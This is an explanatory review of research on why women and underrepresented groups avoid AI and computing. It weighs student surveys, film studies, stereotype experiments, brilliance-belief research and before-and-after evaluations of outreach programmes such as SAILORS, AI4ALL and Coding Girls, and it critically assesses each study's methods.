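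Ren and Olechowski also found that women reported more discrimination than men, and that women who had experienced it from instructors were less likely to intend to stay in engineering. Ren told U of T Engineering that the findings show "biased experiences have a real impact on what careers women choose". The survey doesn't establish this, because it recorded intentions at one point in time, and the result was about engineering as a whole, not AI. But if the link is causal, it is a reason to change the teaching rather than the students' beliefs.

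A later Toronto survey of 165 students in AI courses, *Advancing a Model of Students' Intentional Persistence in Machine Learning* (2022), found that students' short-term plans to continue in machine learning were associated with their degree subject and year of study, while their long-term plans were associated with confidence in the professional role. One plausible reading is that the structure of a degree largely decides whether a student takes another AI course next year, whatever she believes about the field, and that how she sees herself in the job matters more once she is free to choose.

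The survey compared students by gender, student loans, international status and membership of a visible minority, the official Canadian term for people who are neither white nor Indigenous. This last category can hide which groups are missing. In Ren and Olechowski's earlier sample, 84% of students belonged to a visible minority, but only 2% (five or six people) were Black and none were Indigenous. Comparing visible minorities with everyone else at Toronto therefore reveals very little about Black students.

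*Just a little bit on the outside for the whole time* (2023) reports eight follow-up interviews with Toronto students about belonging. The students' views of a career in AI varied with their interest in the subject and their confidence in programming, and some cared more than others about fitting in socially. Eight interviews can suggest what to measure next, but they can't show whether students who feel like outsiders leave more often or whether those students have judged their classmates correctly.

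*Learning AI Without a STEM Background* (2026) describes a programme for people from outside science and technology, whose participants arrived with high interest and low to moderate confidence. It concludes that confidence "rather than motivation" is a primary barrier to AI education. But the survey covered only people who were motivated enough to enrol, so it cannot show how many people a lack of motivation keeps out.

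Within a month, participants' self-reported comfort with using AI rose by an average of 0.9 points on the programme's scale. Those who started out least comfortable gained the most. Some of that pattern would appear even if the programme had no effect, because people who give an unusually low answer once tend to give a more typical one the next time, and people already at the top of the scale can't score any higher.

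*Teaching AI Interactively* (2026) describes a university AI course in which some students had enrolled before and dropped out. They discussed AI methods and wrote code, some using the programming language Python for the first time. By the end, students who had thought of AI as inaccessible were picturing themselves as AI engineers. One recalled having said, "I don't think I would ever become a engineer in this." The course had no comparison group, and any students who dropped out again would not have been there to describe their progress. It kept its maths, teaching formulas with many variables and how neural networks work, so the students revised their opinion of their own abilities rather than finding AI easier than they had thought.

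### Wanting work that helps people

In the 2022 Toronto survey, students who wanted their work to benefit society were less likely to plan a long-term career in AI, and women generally cared more than men about benefiting society. This result bears directly on goal congruity, the match between what a person wants from work and what a field seems to offer. It is unusual for a single study to report both a factor associated with leaving AI and a gender difference in that factor.

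A wish to do good could still have only a modest effect on the make-up of the field. In the invented example in the opening section, 60% of one group and 40% of another held a belief that halved their chance of entering. If the two groups were the same size, the first would still make up 47% of entrants. A wish to do good that kept people out to the same extent would explain only a small part of the gender gap in a field where women are a quarter or a third of the workforce.

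The survey measured what students wanted, not what they believed about AI. Some may have thought, wrongly, that AI jobs offer little chance to help anyone. Others may have reasonably reached that conclusion after seeing that many of the jobs within reach involved advertising or finance. Students who want to help people may also be less committed to AI simply because they are considering medicine or teaching.

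This result seems at odds with the interviews by Ojha and colleagues, in which students worried about AI's harms but none gave them as a reason to avoid it. Ojha and colleagues still think many were probably weighing those harms in their decisions. The Toronto survey gives that guess some support, because a survey can detect a tendency too slight for any one person to mention. But the results could equally differ because the Toronto students were already taking AI courses and thinking about careers, while some of the Americans were only deciding whether to take a first course.

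The Toronto researchers recommend that lecturers discuss the ethics of AI meaningfully. They did not test this, and it could attract students to the field or put them off. A class on biased facial recognition might show a student that the field needs people like her, or confirm that she would rather work elsewhere.

### Whether the deterring beliefs are false

The belief about mathematics is the one students expressed most clearly, and whether it is true depends on the job. Parth had heard from engineers at a company where he was an intern that they "take a bunch of derivatives" and then adjust a model until it fits. As a description of training, this is roughly right. A derivative measures how quickly one quantity changes as another does. During training, a program uses derivatives to decide how to change each of the model's internal numbers:

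new *w* = old *w* − step size × (change in error ÷ change in *w*)

Suppose a model has one internal number, *w*, and predicts *y* by multiplying *x* by *w*. If *w* starts at 1 and the only example in the data has *x* = 2 and *y* = 6, the model predicts 2, so it is off by 4 and its squared error is 16. The derivative of the squared error with respect to *w* is −16. With a step size of 0.05, *w* rises to 1.8, the prediction rises to 3.6 and the squared error falls to 5.76. Training repeats this step many times, and in a large model each step adjusts billions of numbers at once.

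The belief that all AI work needs a lot of maths is a misconception, although it is fair to say this of AI research. Standard software works out the derivatives, so an engineer can train a model without doing any calculus by hand. Inventing a better training method or finding out why a training run has failed requires understanding the maths, but building a service on top of an existing chatbot or drafting rules for how hospitals may use AI requires much less of it.

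However, students usually encounter a course in the field before a job in it, and the belief may be true of the course. Ojha and colleagues raise this point about cybersecurity. Their university required a systems programming class before the security course, which they think may explain why students held this belief about the whole field. Similarly, Mahir was describing a real course when remarking that the AI course involved a lot of maths. A student who avoids that course because of the maths has judged it correctly, but she would be wrong to conclude that no job in AI would suit her.

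The belief that AI work consists of training models is false as a claim about all AI work, because people also collect data, test finished systems, build products around them and write policy. It is less certain how wrong the belief is about the typical job, because Ojha and colleagues rely on an unpublished manuscript for the hiring managers' view.

The work has also changed since those interviews. Companies can now build on large models that others have trained, so training models is a less accurate picture of what most people in AI do. AI systems also write much of the code, which bears on whether Idris is right that AI is for people who have been coding for ages. Years of coding by hand may matter less when a newcomer can describe a program and have a model write it, but somebody still has to notice when the program is wrong, and experienced programmers may be better at that. If models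 take over the routine tasks, the work left for people could become more mathematical. A careers adviser who tells students in 2026 that the coding barrier has gone would, like Idris, be relying on an untested belief.

Beliefs about the people in AI are harder to call true or false. Many of these people probably are very good at what they do, so "they're really smart" may be accurate. It becomes a misconception when a student concludes from it that nobody can learn the necessary skills. The interviews do not show how many students drew that conclusion, though experiments on brilliance beliefs test what happens when people do.

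The ethical worries were mostly accurate. Henry mentioned search engines reinforcing prejudice and self-driving cars hitting people, and both have happened. Ojha and colleagues recommend showing students projects in which AI benefits society. None of the students quoted believed that AI work does only harm, which is the belief this would correct. Parth, who said that AI had caused both intentional and accidental harm, also thought it useful to almost every business.

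Most of these students' comments date from before the public had chatbots. The first two Toronto surveys and the study by Barretto and colleagues appeared before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Ojha and colleagues published their study less than four months after the release, so they almost certainly did the interviews before it. Quincy listed AI as one of the "buzzwords" of the day, along with virtual reality and blockchain. A student who now uses a chatbot for every assignment may find AI less mysterious, or may have started to wonder whether it will leave her a job in computing. Familiarity has not removed self-doubt among the participants in *Learning AI Without a STEM Background*, many of whom were still uncomfortable in 2026 interpreting an AI system's output or judging its limits.

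## Film portrayals and experiments on stereotypes

Many of the students Ojha and colleagues interviewed had a definite picture of AI before they took a course in it, and popular film is one possible source. In *Who Makes AI?*, Cave, Dihal and colleagues (2023) counted the people who create AI in a hundred years of cinema and argued that the way films show them is probably discouraging women from the field.

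### A century of AI makers on screen

The team began with 1,413 high-grossing or prize-winning films from 1920 to 2020. Barker writes in *How do you picture AI scientists?* that the team drew on lists in publications such as *The Guardian* and *Wired UK*, and defined AI as "autonomous technology", so *Metropolis* and *The Terminator* count but films about Frankenstein's monster don't. AI featured in 142 of the films, and 86 of those showed or mentioned someone who made it. These films included 116 AI makers, whose gender the team determined from the pronouns in the film.

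Nine of the 116 makers (8%) were female. The total includes ten male robots, aliens, animals or AIs, nine companies led by men, a female alien, and a female emoji who runs a company. Counting only individual humans leaves 88 men and 7 women, which barely changes the female share (7%). Five of the nine female makers were a man's employee, wife or daughter.

Cave and colleagues compare the 8% with an estimate that women make up 22% of real AI professionals, and conclude that film is even more male than the industry. But this compares a century of films with a recent workforce. The first female AI maker in the sample appeared in *Austin Powers* in 1997, and six of the nine appeared between 2013 and 2018. If half of the 116 makers came from films released since 1997, women's share in those films would be about 16%, which is still below 22% but much closer to it. Someone choosing a degree today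 has probably seen more of the recent films than the old ones.

The team also coded 38 of the makers as geniuses, including Tony Stark in *Iron Man*, who designs his first circuit board at age four. All but one were male, which Cave and colleagues connect with research showing that people associate exceptional intellect with men. However, most of this imbalance follows from the shortage of women among the makers. About a third of all the makers were geniuses, so if gender made no difference, about three of the nine female makers would have been. Only one was, and a shortfall at least that large would happen by chance about one time in seven. The films include too few female makers to show that film-makers reserve genius for men.

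### From the screen to a career

In its abstract, *Who makes AI?* calls the effect of a profession's media portrayals on career choices "well established". The study assumed this effect and tested whether women were scarce on screen. Barker overlooks this when summarizing the study as further evidence of a link between on-screen portrayals and the workforce.

Cave and colleagues support the premise partly with a survey by the Geena Davis Institute, which studies gender in the media. In it, 63% of women working in science and technology called Dana Scully, the scientist in *The X-Files*, a role model. In a blog post about their study, Cave and colleagues make the stronger claim that these women said Scully was a reason they went into science. Even that claim would leave out viewers who admired Scully but chose other careers. To estimate her effect, a researcher would have to compare viewers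 with similar girls who never watched the programme, because girls who already liked science may have been more likely to watch.

They also cite a Women in Tech UK survey of 1,000 women, in which 18% named "perceptions" as the main thing that puts women off working in technology. The question asked for respondents' opinions about women in general.

The workforce can also influence what appears on screen, since a film-maker who wants a believable AI laboratory may fill it with men. Trends over time don't settle the matter either. Steinke (2017), in *Adolescent Girls' STEM Identity Formation and Media Images of STEM Professionals*, notes that television dramas such as *CSI* and *Bones* brought more women scientists to the screen. Women's share of American computing degrees fell during much of the same period, but the characters were mostly forensic scientists, and a girl who wanted to be like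 them would have had little reason to study computing.

### Changing a classroom

Experiments avoid this problem because the researchers decide who sees which picture. Most have studied computing in general, and many of the best known are by the psychologist Sapna Cheryan and her collaborators.

In *Ambient belonging* (Cheryan, Plaut and colleagues, 2009), undergraduates who were not majoring in computer science entered a small room in Stanford's computer science building. Half saw *Star Trek* posters, science fiction books and stacked soda cans, while the rest saw nature posters, neutral books and water bottles. In Learning and the Brain's *Meet the Speakers*, Cheryan recalls modelling the *Star Trek* room on a company that had interviewed her for an internship.

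Women in the neutral room were significantly more interested in majoring in computer science than women in the room with stereotypical objects, and about as interested as the men. Men's interest was similar in both rooms. In another of the four studies in *Ambient belonging*, the stereotypical objects reduced women's interest even when everyone in the setting was a woman.

Master, Cheryan and Meltzoff (2016), in *Computing Whether She Belongs*, tested the same idea with 269 high-school students in two experiments, one using photographs of the classrooms and the other using written descriptions. Girls were again more interested in taking a course in the neutral classroom, while boys' interest didn't differ between the two classrooms. The study extends the finding to a younger group, but it isn't an independent replication because its research team overlaps with that of the first study.

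Master and colleagues also asked the students how much they felt they would belong in the course. Girls' lower sense of belonging statistically explained the gender difference in interest, even after controlling for how well students expected to do and how useful they thought computing was. This fits the theory but is weaker evidence than the effect of the classroom itself, because the researchers randomly assigned only the classrooms. A girl who had lost interest for some other reason might also have reported that she wouldn't fit in.

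### Changing an article or a stranger

In Cheryan's experiment with made-up newspaper articles, described in the opening section, both articles reported that a third of computer science majors call themselves "geeks." One article presented this as proof that nothing had changed, and the other as a sharp decline. The women who became more interested had therefore read the same figure as the other women, but a different account of where the field was heading.

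Cheryan and colleagues report that women who read about the decline were also more interested than women who read no article. This suggests that many women already had a discouraging picture, which the article partly displaced. Without a group that reads no article, an experiment can't show whether the stereotype lowers interest or the alternative raises it.

The experiment had only 54 participants, including men. If half were women, each article had at most about 13 female readers. With two groups that small, a difference is statistically significant only if *d* is about 0.8 or more, which is large by the usual convention. Significant effects in small experiments therefore tend to be larger than the true effect, because a modest effect reaches significance only when chance has inflated it.

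In another experiment, undergraduate women chatted for less than two minutes with an actor posing as a computer science major. Half met someone with glasses, a fondness for video games and a T-shirt that read "I code therefore I am". The others met someone in a plain T-shirt who liked spending time with friends. Women who met the stereotypical student were less interested in majoring in computer science, and the difference persisted two weeks later.

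The actor's gender made no difference in the experiment. This matters for the film study, which counts characters by gender and recommends more women in leading roles. If films have the same effect as the experiment, a female genius who cares only about her machines could put women off as much as Tony Stark does. Showing ordinary people doing the job might help more, whatever their gender. Cheryan made a similar suggestion in the University of Washington's *Of girls and geeks* (2009), hoping that films and television would show computer scientists who are "typical people".

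In the same piece, she suggested that the stereotype may also keep many men out of computing. The experiments found no such effect, but at their size they could easily miss a modest one. If the stereotype does deter men, correcting it would change women's share by less than if it deterred only women.

### Whether the stereotype is common and false

When describing computer scientists, 84% of high-school students and 67% of college students mentioned at least one feature that Cheryan and colleagues count as stereotypical. But the list for the high-school students included being intelligent and technically oriented, which fairly describe most computer scientists. The percentages therefore overstate how many students hold a false belief.

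In *Do Gender Differences in Perceived Prototypical Computer Scientists and Engineers Contribute to...*, Ehrlinger, Plant and colleagues (2017) found that college women described computer scientists' intellectual traits in more stereotyped ways than college men did. The study was a survey, so it cannot show that these descriptions reduced anyone's interest. It suggests that the stereotype may be more common among women as well as more discouraging to them.

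Researchers also disagree about how wrong the usual picture is. McChesney and colleagues (2022) compared the career interests of people in computing, or hoping to enter it, with the US Department of Labor's profile of those jobs. They found a mismatch and warned that stereotypical descriptions could deter women. In *Computer science work and interest profiles*, Su, Putka and Rounds (2023) challenged the comparison, saying it used people whom McChesney and colleagues "believed to be" in computing or aiming for it. If many were neither, their interests would be a poor test of the profile's accuracy.

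### Telling children who is interested

In *Gender stereotypes about interests start early and cause gender disparities in computer science and engineering*, Master, Meltzoff and Cheryan (2021) surveyed 2,277 children and teenagers. The belief that girls don't want to program was more widespread than the belief that girls are less able to. Girls who believed more strongly that girls don't want to program were less interested in computing and engineering themselves.

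The team ran two experiments with 172 children in total to test whether the belief could cause the lack of interest. They told girls aged eight and nine that girls were less interested than boys in one activity, and that girls and boys were equally interested in another. The girls were less interested in the first activity. The researchers had invented the difference, so the girls could not have been responding to anything they had already heard about the activity.

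The experiments measured interest in a single activity, and a child gives up very little by preferring another one. They also raise a difficulty for anyone trying to correct misconceptions. Boys do report more interest in computing than girls on average, so a girl can be right about this and still wrongly conclude that computing is not for her. A campaign that opens by lamenting how few girls like computing could strengthen the belief it is trying to counter.

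### Messages about brilliance

Bian, Leslie and colleagues (2018), in *Messages about brilliance undermine women's interest in educational and professional opportunities*, ran six experiments on the effects of telling people that success depends on exceptional intellect. Some participants read about an opportunity that called for brilliance, and others about one that called for dedication. The emphasis on brilliance lowered women's interest relative to men's. Cave and colleagues cite this work to argue that films full of geniuses may discourage women. But the experiments used descriptions of what an opportunity requires, and people watching *Iron Man* may not treat the film as information about what a job requires.

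An earlier study by Bian and two colleagues, *Gender stereotypes about intellectual ability emerge early and influence children's interests* (2017), found a similar pattern in children. Girls aged six and seven were less keen than boys on a game for children who are "really, really smart", but no less keen on one for children who try very hard.

The best-known evidence outside the laboratory comes from Leslie, Cimpian and colleagues (2015), in *Expectations of brilliance underlie gender distributions across academic disciplines*. They surveyed about 1,800 academics and graduate students in 30 fields at American universities on how much success in their own field depends on a special aptitude that can't be taught. They then compared each field's average answer with the share of its PhDs earned by women.

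The more a field's members stressed brilliance, the smaller women's share of its PhDs. The correlation across the 30 fields was −0.60, so differences in these beliefs statistically account for about 36% (0.60 squared) of the variation in women's share. Black Americans also earned a smaller share of PhDs in the fields that stressed brilliance more.

In a critical comment in *Science* the same year, the economists Donna Ginther and Shulamit Kahn argued that the fields differ in the mathematical and verbal abilities of the people who enter them, and that brilliance beliefs no longer predicted women's share of PhDs once the analysis included test scores. On this view, academics think a subject like physics requires brilliance partly because it requires a lot of mathematics, and the mathematics explains the shortage of women.

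Cimpian and Leslie replied that this analysis was unreliable because the variables in it overlapped too much. When two predictors rise and fall together, a regression has little information with which to tell their effects apart. Statisticians measure the problem with the variance inflation factor:

variance inflation factor = 1 ÷ (1 − *R*²)

Here *R*² is the share of one predictor's variation that the other predictors explain. An *R*² of 0.9 gives a factor of 10, a common warning level, and makes the estimated effect about three times as uncertain as it would be without the overlap. Cimpian and Leslie reported that the overlap in Ginther and Kahn's analysis exceeded recommended limits more than a hundredfold, and that brilliance beliefs still predicted women's share in analyses that avoided the problem.

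Their reply is a convincing criticism of that analysis, but thirty fields are still few data points for separating correlated explanations. Storage and colleagues (2016) added some support with a different measure, the frequency of "brilliant" and "genius" in more than 14 million student reviews of university teachers. Fields where students used these words more often had fewer women and Black Americans among their PhDs, even after allowing for mathematics scores. Some of the researchers had also worked on the original study.

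Neither result shows that the belief came before the gender imbalance. A field may acquire a reputation for genius because men dominate it and people associate genius with men. The 2015 survey also measured what academics believe, whereas the argument about misconceptions depends on what potential entrants believe. Academics could pass the belief on to students, or they could act on it by encouraging students they consider brilliant. In the second case, a woman might lose her chance of a PhD without holding any false belief about the field.

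### Work with other people

The survey of Toronto students in the previous section linked a wish to benefit society with weaker plans for a career in AI. Diekman, Brown and colleagues (2010), in *Seeking congruity between goals and roles*, found something similar for science and technology in general. People thought these careers offered less chance to work with or help others, and those who valued these goals more were less interested in the careers, even after allowing for their experience and confidence in science and maths.

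In *Malleability in communal goals and beliefs influences attraction to STEM careers* (2011), Diekman and colleagues tested part of this by having college women read about a newly qualified scientist's typical day. According to Cheryan and colleagues' summary, women who read about a day of collaborative tasks felt more positive about science careers than those who read about a day of working alone.

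This comparison varied only working with people, which is different from helping them. A researcher who works alone, for example, may be improving cancer screening. The experiment therefore supports telling students how much scientific work happens in teams. The concern in the Toronto survey was benefit to society, and the experiment doesn't show that telling students AI benefits society would have the same effect. It also measured attitudes towards science careers in general, and a woman who becomes keener on science may choose biology rather than AI.

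### Experiments on how people describe AI

Recent experiments deal with AI itself but measure other outcomes. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute to Them* (2026), Chen, Kim and colleagues assigned 470 American adults to watch one of three short videos about language models, or no video. Each video presented the models as machines, tools or companions, but all three had the same narrator, introduction and explanation of how models learn. The team excluded people who had studied or worked in computing.

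The table gives the main differences on scales from 1 to 7. The approximate values of *d* are calculated from the published averages and confidence intervals.

| What Chen and colleagues measured | Higher group | Comparison group | Approximate *d* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that the models have mental capacities | Companion video, 2.76 | All others, 2.40 | 0.4 |
| How humanlike the models seem | Companion video, 2.62 | All others, 2.15 | 0.4 |
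| Trust in what the models write | Tool video, 4.77 | Companion video, 4.31 | 0.4 |
| Confidence in using the models | Tool video, 5.39 | No video, 4.70 | 0.6 |
| Overall feelings about the models | Machine video, 4.98 | No video, 4.48 | 0.4 |

For the remaining question, the one closest to careers, participants rated how confident they were that they could write code to modify a language model if they received the necessary training. Their answers did not differ reliably between the groups. With about 117 people in each, a comparison of two groups has an 80% chance of detecting a *d* of 0.37, so the study may have missed a small effect, but a large one is unlikely. The tool video made people more confident in using a language model but did not detectably change their confidence that they could learn to modify one. Interest in products and interest in the profession may need to be treated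 separately.

In a second experiment, with 604 people in August 2025, Chen and colleagues confirmed the effect on beliefs about mental capacities and measured how much participants relied on a model's answers. Neither experiment included a question about interest in studying or working in AI.

Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, tested whether humanlike wording changes how people see AI. They analysed answers from 815 Americans who had read seven or eight pages about either language models or recommendation systems, or a separate set of warnings about AI. The articles on each technology came in two versions with the same content, one worded in more humanlike terms. For instance, readers of the humanlike version were told that nobody understands how the models "think", while readers of the other were told that nobody understands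 the mechanisms behind them.

The wording had little or no immediate effect on what readers thought about responsibility for harm, loss of control, jobs, safety testing or AI's effect on society. This is compatible with the effect of the companion video, because Chen and colleagues varied what viewers were told about what language models are, while Hou and colleagues changed only the wording. The two teams also asked about different beliefs, which may matter.

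The 97 people who read the warnings rated AI's effect on society less favourably afterwards. The Bayes factor was about 147,000, which means the data were that many times more likely if views had shifted than if they had not. This is strong evidence of a change but doesn't measure its size. After several pages of warnings, readers could also guess what the researchers expected, and some may have answered accordingly.

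Hou and colleagues did not measure career interest either, so their results do not show whether alarming accounts of AI drive people away from the field or attract those who want to make it safer. Applying the older experiments to AI requires assuming that AI is like computing in general. That is plausible for the stereotype of brilliance, because students already describe people in AI as really smart. It is less certain for *Star Trek* posters and soda cans, which teenagers may no longer associate with an AI company.

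### How far a change in interest goes

The experiments give good reason to think that stereotypes can affect how interested women say they are in computing. Different teams have found related effects in adults and children, using different materials. The experiments tell us much less about how many careers stereotypes affect, because rating your interest on a scale doesn't commit you to years of study for a degree.

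The timing of these experiments also matters. Cheryan and colleagues cite figures from 2010 showing that men starting college in the United States were more than four times as likely as women to intend to major in computer science or engineering. Even if every woman who intended to major in these subjects had graduated in them, most of the gap would have remained. An experiment on undergraduates who have already chosen other subjects therefore tests people who made much of the decision earlier. The studies of schoolchildren test people closer to the right age, but a nine-year-old will not choose a degree for almost a decade.

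Even a small effect on women's interest in computing would bring in many more women if it lasted, though most of the gap with men would remain. As a rough calculation, suppose 8% of men and 2% of women are interested enough to choose computing, and that interest follows a bell curve with the same spread in both groups. The averages would then differ by about 0.65 standard deviations. Raising women's average by 0.2 standard deviations would bring the percentage of women choosing computing from 2% to about 3.2%, and raising it by 0.36 would bring it to about 4.5%.

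The longest follow-up described here is two weeks, so these experiments can't establish lasting effects. The effect of one conversation or article could fade within months as people return to their earlier views. Years of films, jokes and classrooms that repeat the same stereotype could also have a much larger effect than a single exposure in a laboratory. A direct test would randomly assign schools to different portrayals of people who work in AI, then use the schools' records to check which pupils enrolled in a course.

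## Outreach programmes measured before and after

Outreach programmes give students far longer contact with AI than a laboratory experiment does, and some let them build working systems. They also change many things at once. Most organisers have measured the effect by asking students the same questions before and after, usually without a comparison group.

### Two weeks at Stanford

In 2015, SAILORS, the Stanford summer programme that grew into AI4ALL, admitted 24 girls about to enter tenth grade from 213 applicants. It was free, and more than 40 graduate students and professors volunteered to run it. According to Vachovsky and colleagues, some of whom founded the programme, the organisers looked for high marks in maths and science, strong references and enthusiasm for AI. They did not require programming experience, but every girl they admitted had some.

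Each morning began with breakfast and a lecture from a professor, followed by a class on one technical idea from the lecture. The girls also had sessions on teamwork and on dealing with everyday slights, and they visited Google to meet women engineers. For two hours a day, they worked in groups of six on one of four humanitarian research projects, which covered hospital hygiene, disaster relief, cancer genetics and self-driving cars.

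The hospital group built a program to check whether doctors use the hand-sanitiser dispenser before entering a room. The girls first recorded a video and labelled each frame by whether someone was using the dispenser. They then programmed background subtraction, which compares each frame with the empty scene and treats a large enough difference as a person. At first they used trial and error to choose which part of the picture to examine and how large a difference should count. Later they learned cross-validation, which picks a setting using part of the data and checks it on the rest.

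Finally, they programmed a linear classifier, which learns from labelled examples how much weight to give each feature of a picture. They compared the two methods with the F-score:

*F* = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of flagged frames that show someone using the dispenser, and recall is the share of all frames showing dispenser use that the program flags. If a program flags 10 frames, 8 of them correctly, but 16 frames show the dispenser in use, precision is 0.8, recall is 0.5 and *F* is about 0.62. Simple accuracy would be misleading here because, if people use the dispenser in only 5% of frames, a program that always answers "no" is 95% accurate but never detects any use. The linear classifier did much better than background subtraction.

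The table gives some of the average answers from all 24 girls, on scales from 1 to 5.

| Question | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| How likely are you to have a career in AI? | 3.50 | 4.08 |
| How likely are you to study AI? | 3.79 | 4.25 |
| Do you know girls you are comfortable asking for help with computer science? | 3.08 | 3.92 |
| Can you succeed in AI? | 4.17 | 4.50 |
| How likely are you to major in computer science? | 4.29 | 4.58 |
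| Interest in learning more about AI and doing research in it | 4.71 | 4.75 |

The likelihood of an AI career rose by the equivalent of 14 of the 24 girls moving up one point. Interest in AI barely changed, but it had little room to rise among girls who had competed for a place on an AI course.

When asked afterwards, 83% of the girls said their view of who can succeed in computer science had changed. Many now thought that anyone could succeed, or that computer scientists could have other interests. Such changes are needed if stereotypes keep people out of the field. However, the girls did not answer anonymously, and staff had discussed some of the programme's goals with them, so some may have given the answers they thought staff wanted.

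There is less evidence that the girls arrived with false beliefs about AI itself. In Stanford HAI's article on AI4ALL, the Stanford programme's director, Juan Carlos Niebles, says that students "come in thinking AI is about 'Terminators' and bad robots". But when the 2015 group first described the problems people in AI work on, their answers were vague rather than wrong. They mentioned solving society's problems and making life easier. After two weeks they knew more and gave more specific answers, mentioning models that classify diseases or birds.

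Vachovsky and colleagues acknowledge that the programme did not reach low-income, Black or Latino students, and that its students had other chances to learn about computing. They also had no comparison group, though the 189 girls they turned away could have served as one.

### From SAILORS to AI4ALL

By 2020, AI4ALL was running summer programmes at 16 universities and had about 500 graduates. Stanford HAI reports that 85% of graduates had declared a computer science major or intended to. Some of that interest may predate the programmes, since the first SAILORS group rated their chance of choosing this major at 4.29 out of 5 before the first lecture.

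AI4ALL's main programme now serves university students. It accepted 1,504 of 3,092 applicants from July 2024 to December 2025, according to AI4ALL's *From Access to Advancement* (2026). Of the 233 former students who answered a survey, 152 (65%) had obtained internships after the programme. Students who had obtained internships may have been more willing to reply.

The report also claims that AI4ALL graduates "get hired at 2x national rate", comparing the 68% of those polled who found a technology internship or full-time job with the 30% of recent American graduates who get jobs in their field. These figures are not directly comparable, because an internship counts towards the first but not the second, and AI4ALL selects its students from a large pool of applicants who want to work in technology.

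The internship rate within the programme was 49% for women and nonbinary students who were Black, Latino or Indigenous, and 81% for students in none of these groups. If the four groups in the survey were about equal in size, each rate has a margin of error of 10 to 13 points, which is too small to explain the 32-point gap. The students had all taken the same programme, so much of the gap must be due to other things, such as their year of study or how employers treated them.

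AI4ALL may now be able to run a better test. In 2025 it put about 600 applicants on a waiting list, and its chief executive, Bo Young Lee, describes them as "every bit as motivated and ready" as those it admitted. If that is true, AI4ALL could compare the two groups' degrees and jobs in a few years.

### One-day workshops in Australia

SAILORS chose girls who were already keen on AI, whereas the charity Day of AI Australia runs one-day workshops for whole school groups, which include many pupils with no interest in an AI career. *Gender Differences in AI Literacy Workshop Outcomes and Deepfake Engagement* (Renzella, Bergh and colleagues, 2026), by researchers from the charity and the University of New South Wales, analyses surveys of 199 pupils before the workshop and 136 after it at two mixed state schools.

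Before the workshop, interest in an AI career averaged 1.55 out of 5 among girls and 2.06 among boys. The two groups rated their knowledge of AI almost equally, so a general lack of knowledge is unlikely to explain the gap. Afterwards, girls' interest was 0.45 points higher (*d* = 0.52), close to the boys' level. Boys' interest had not changed significantly. Both averages were still below the point on the scale that meant "interested".

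The surveys were anonymous, so Renzella and colleagues could not match each pupil's two answers. The second survey included 29% fewer girls. If all the missing girls had given the lowest rating the first time, their absence alone would have raised the average from 1.55 to about 1.77, which is half the reported increase. That is close to the worst case, but without a control group there is no way to tell how much of the increase came from their absence.

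The researchers also did not correct their p-values for multiple comparisons. Their table lists 16 changes, so a strict correction would require a p-value below about 0.003. The rise in girls' interest in AI careers meets that threshold (p = 0.002), but a similar rise for computer science careers does not (p = 0.005). The researchers report no direct test of whether girls changed more than boys. A rough calculation from the published figures gives a p-value of about 0.02 for that difference in AI careers, so it is probably not due to chance.

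A companion study covers a wider range of schools, two of them for girls only. Bergh, Vassar and colleagues (2026), in *AI Literacy, Safety Awareness, and STEM Career Aspirations of Australian Secondary Students*, surveyed 205 pupils before the workshop and 163 after. Interest in AI careers rose slightly, equivalent to a *d* of roughly 0.4. The share of pupils who knew that Netflix uses AI rose from 38% to 66%. The share who thought a microwave does stayed at about one in ten, so the pupils were not simply ticking more boxes. Bergh and colleagues do not claim that any of these changes last, and suggest that a single day may be too little to affect careers.

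### When interest falls

A programme can also make a job less attractive. The National Action Council for Minorities in Engineering (NACME) ran a machine learning boot camp with Google for undergraduates from underrepresented ethnic groups. NACME's *Applied Machine Learning Bootcamps* gives results from 59 respondents for the first summer, 2021. Their average interest in becoming machine learning engineers started at 3.58 out of 5 and fell, though NACME does not give the later figure. Their average interest in AI research rose to 3.58.

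The 2022 results suggest another fall. Machine learning engineering started at 3.62, but by the end it was not among the top three careers, the third of which scored 3.30. At one of the three universities, Kentucky, it scored 4.21, so the average at the other two must have been much lower. NACME nevertheless reports "increasing enthusiasm" for both AI research and machine learning engineering.

Some students may have lost interest because they had started with an overly optimistic view of the job, and others because they found an AI career they preferred, so a fall in interest does not necessarily mean the boot camp failed. Like SAILORS, the boot camp had no comparison group.

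### Trials with a comparison group

The closest thing to a direct test is the Behavioural Insights Team's *GBIC Belonging*, which randomly assigned whole primary schools in England to three groups. The first group taught children aged nine and ten a lesson about AI, with homework, a follow-up lesson and prompts for parents to discuss computing at home. Its teachers also received advice on including girls. The second taught a 12-week course on careers in science and technology, in which pupils met a woman who worked in the field. The third taught its usual computing lessons.

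Neither programme had a significant effect on girls' sense of belonging in computing or their attitudes to it. On the four-point belonging scale, the estimated effects were 0.007 for the AI lessons (*d* ≈ 0.01) and 0.024 for the role models (*d* ≈ 0.05). Girls offered the AI lessons were 5.6 percentage points more likely to say they intended to study computing, but this result was no longer significant once the evaluators allowed for the number of outcomes they had tested.

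The pandemic disrupted the trial, and only 175 of the 252 schools finished it. Several teachers sent the prompts to parents monthly or all at once instead of weekly. The results therefore don't rule out a benefit from a better-run programme. The programme tested may also have targeted the wrong barrier for this age group, because girls already scored an average of about 3 out of 4 for belonging, only slightly below boys.

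In *The Impact of the “Coding Girls” Program*, Basiglio, Del Boca and Pronzato (2023) evaluated a course for 16- and 17-year-olds in Turin by randomly choosing which of 28 classes took it first. Computer labs, including a module on adding AI to websites, took up three quarters of the course, and the rest included meetings with role models. The course was meant to attract girls but also taught boys. The share of girls who considered themselves good programmers rose from 3% to 18%, yet their plans to take a degree in science or technology did not change. Among boys, the share with such plans rose from 22% to 44%.

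The programme was designed to narrow the gap in ambitions between girls and boys, but it seems to have widened it. Basiglio and colleagues attribute the lack of change among girls to stereotypes learned early, but the trial did not test that explanation. The estimate for boys is imprecise because the trial included fewer than 170 of them, across ten schools.

The strongest evidence that outreach can change what people do later comes from a trial of science and engineering programmes in general. In *STEM Summer Programs for Underrepresented Youth Increase STEM Degrees*, Cohodes, Ho and Robles (2022) followed three cohorts of high-achieving American students who were randomly assigned to one of three programmes or a control group. According to J-PAL, 35% of participants were Black and 43% Hispanic. Within six years of leaving school, 52% of the control group had earned a degree in science,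 technology, engineering or maths (STEM), compared with 64% of students offered a place on either of the two programmes held mainly on campus, which lasted one week and six weeks.

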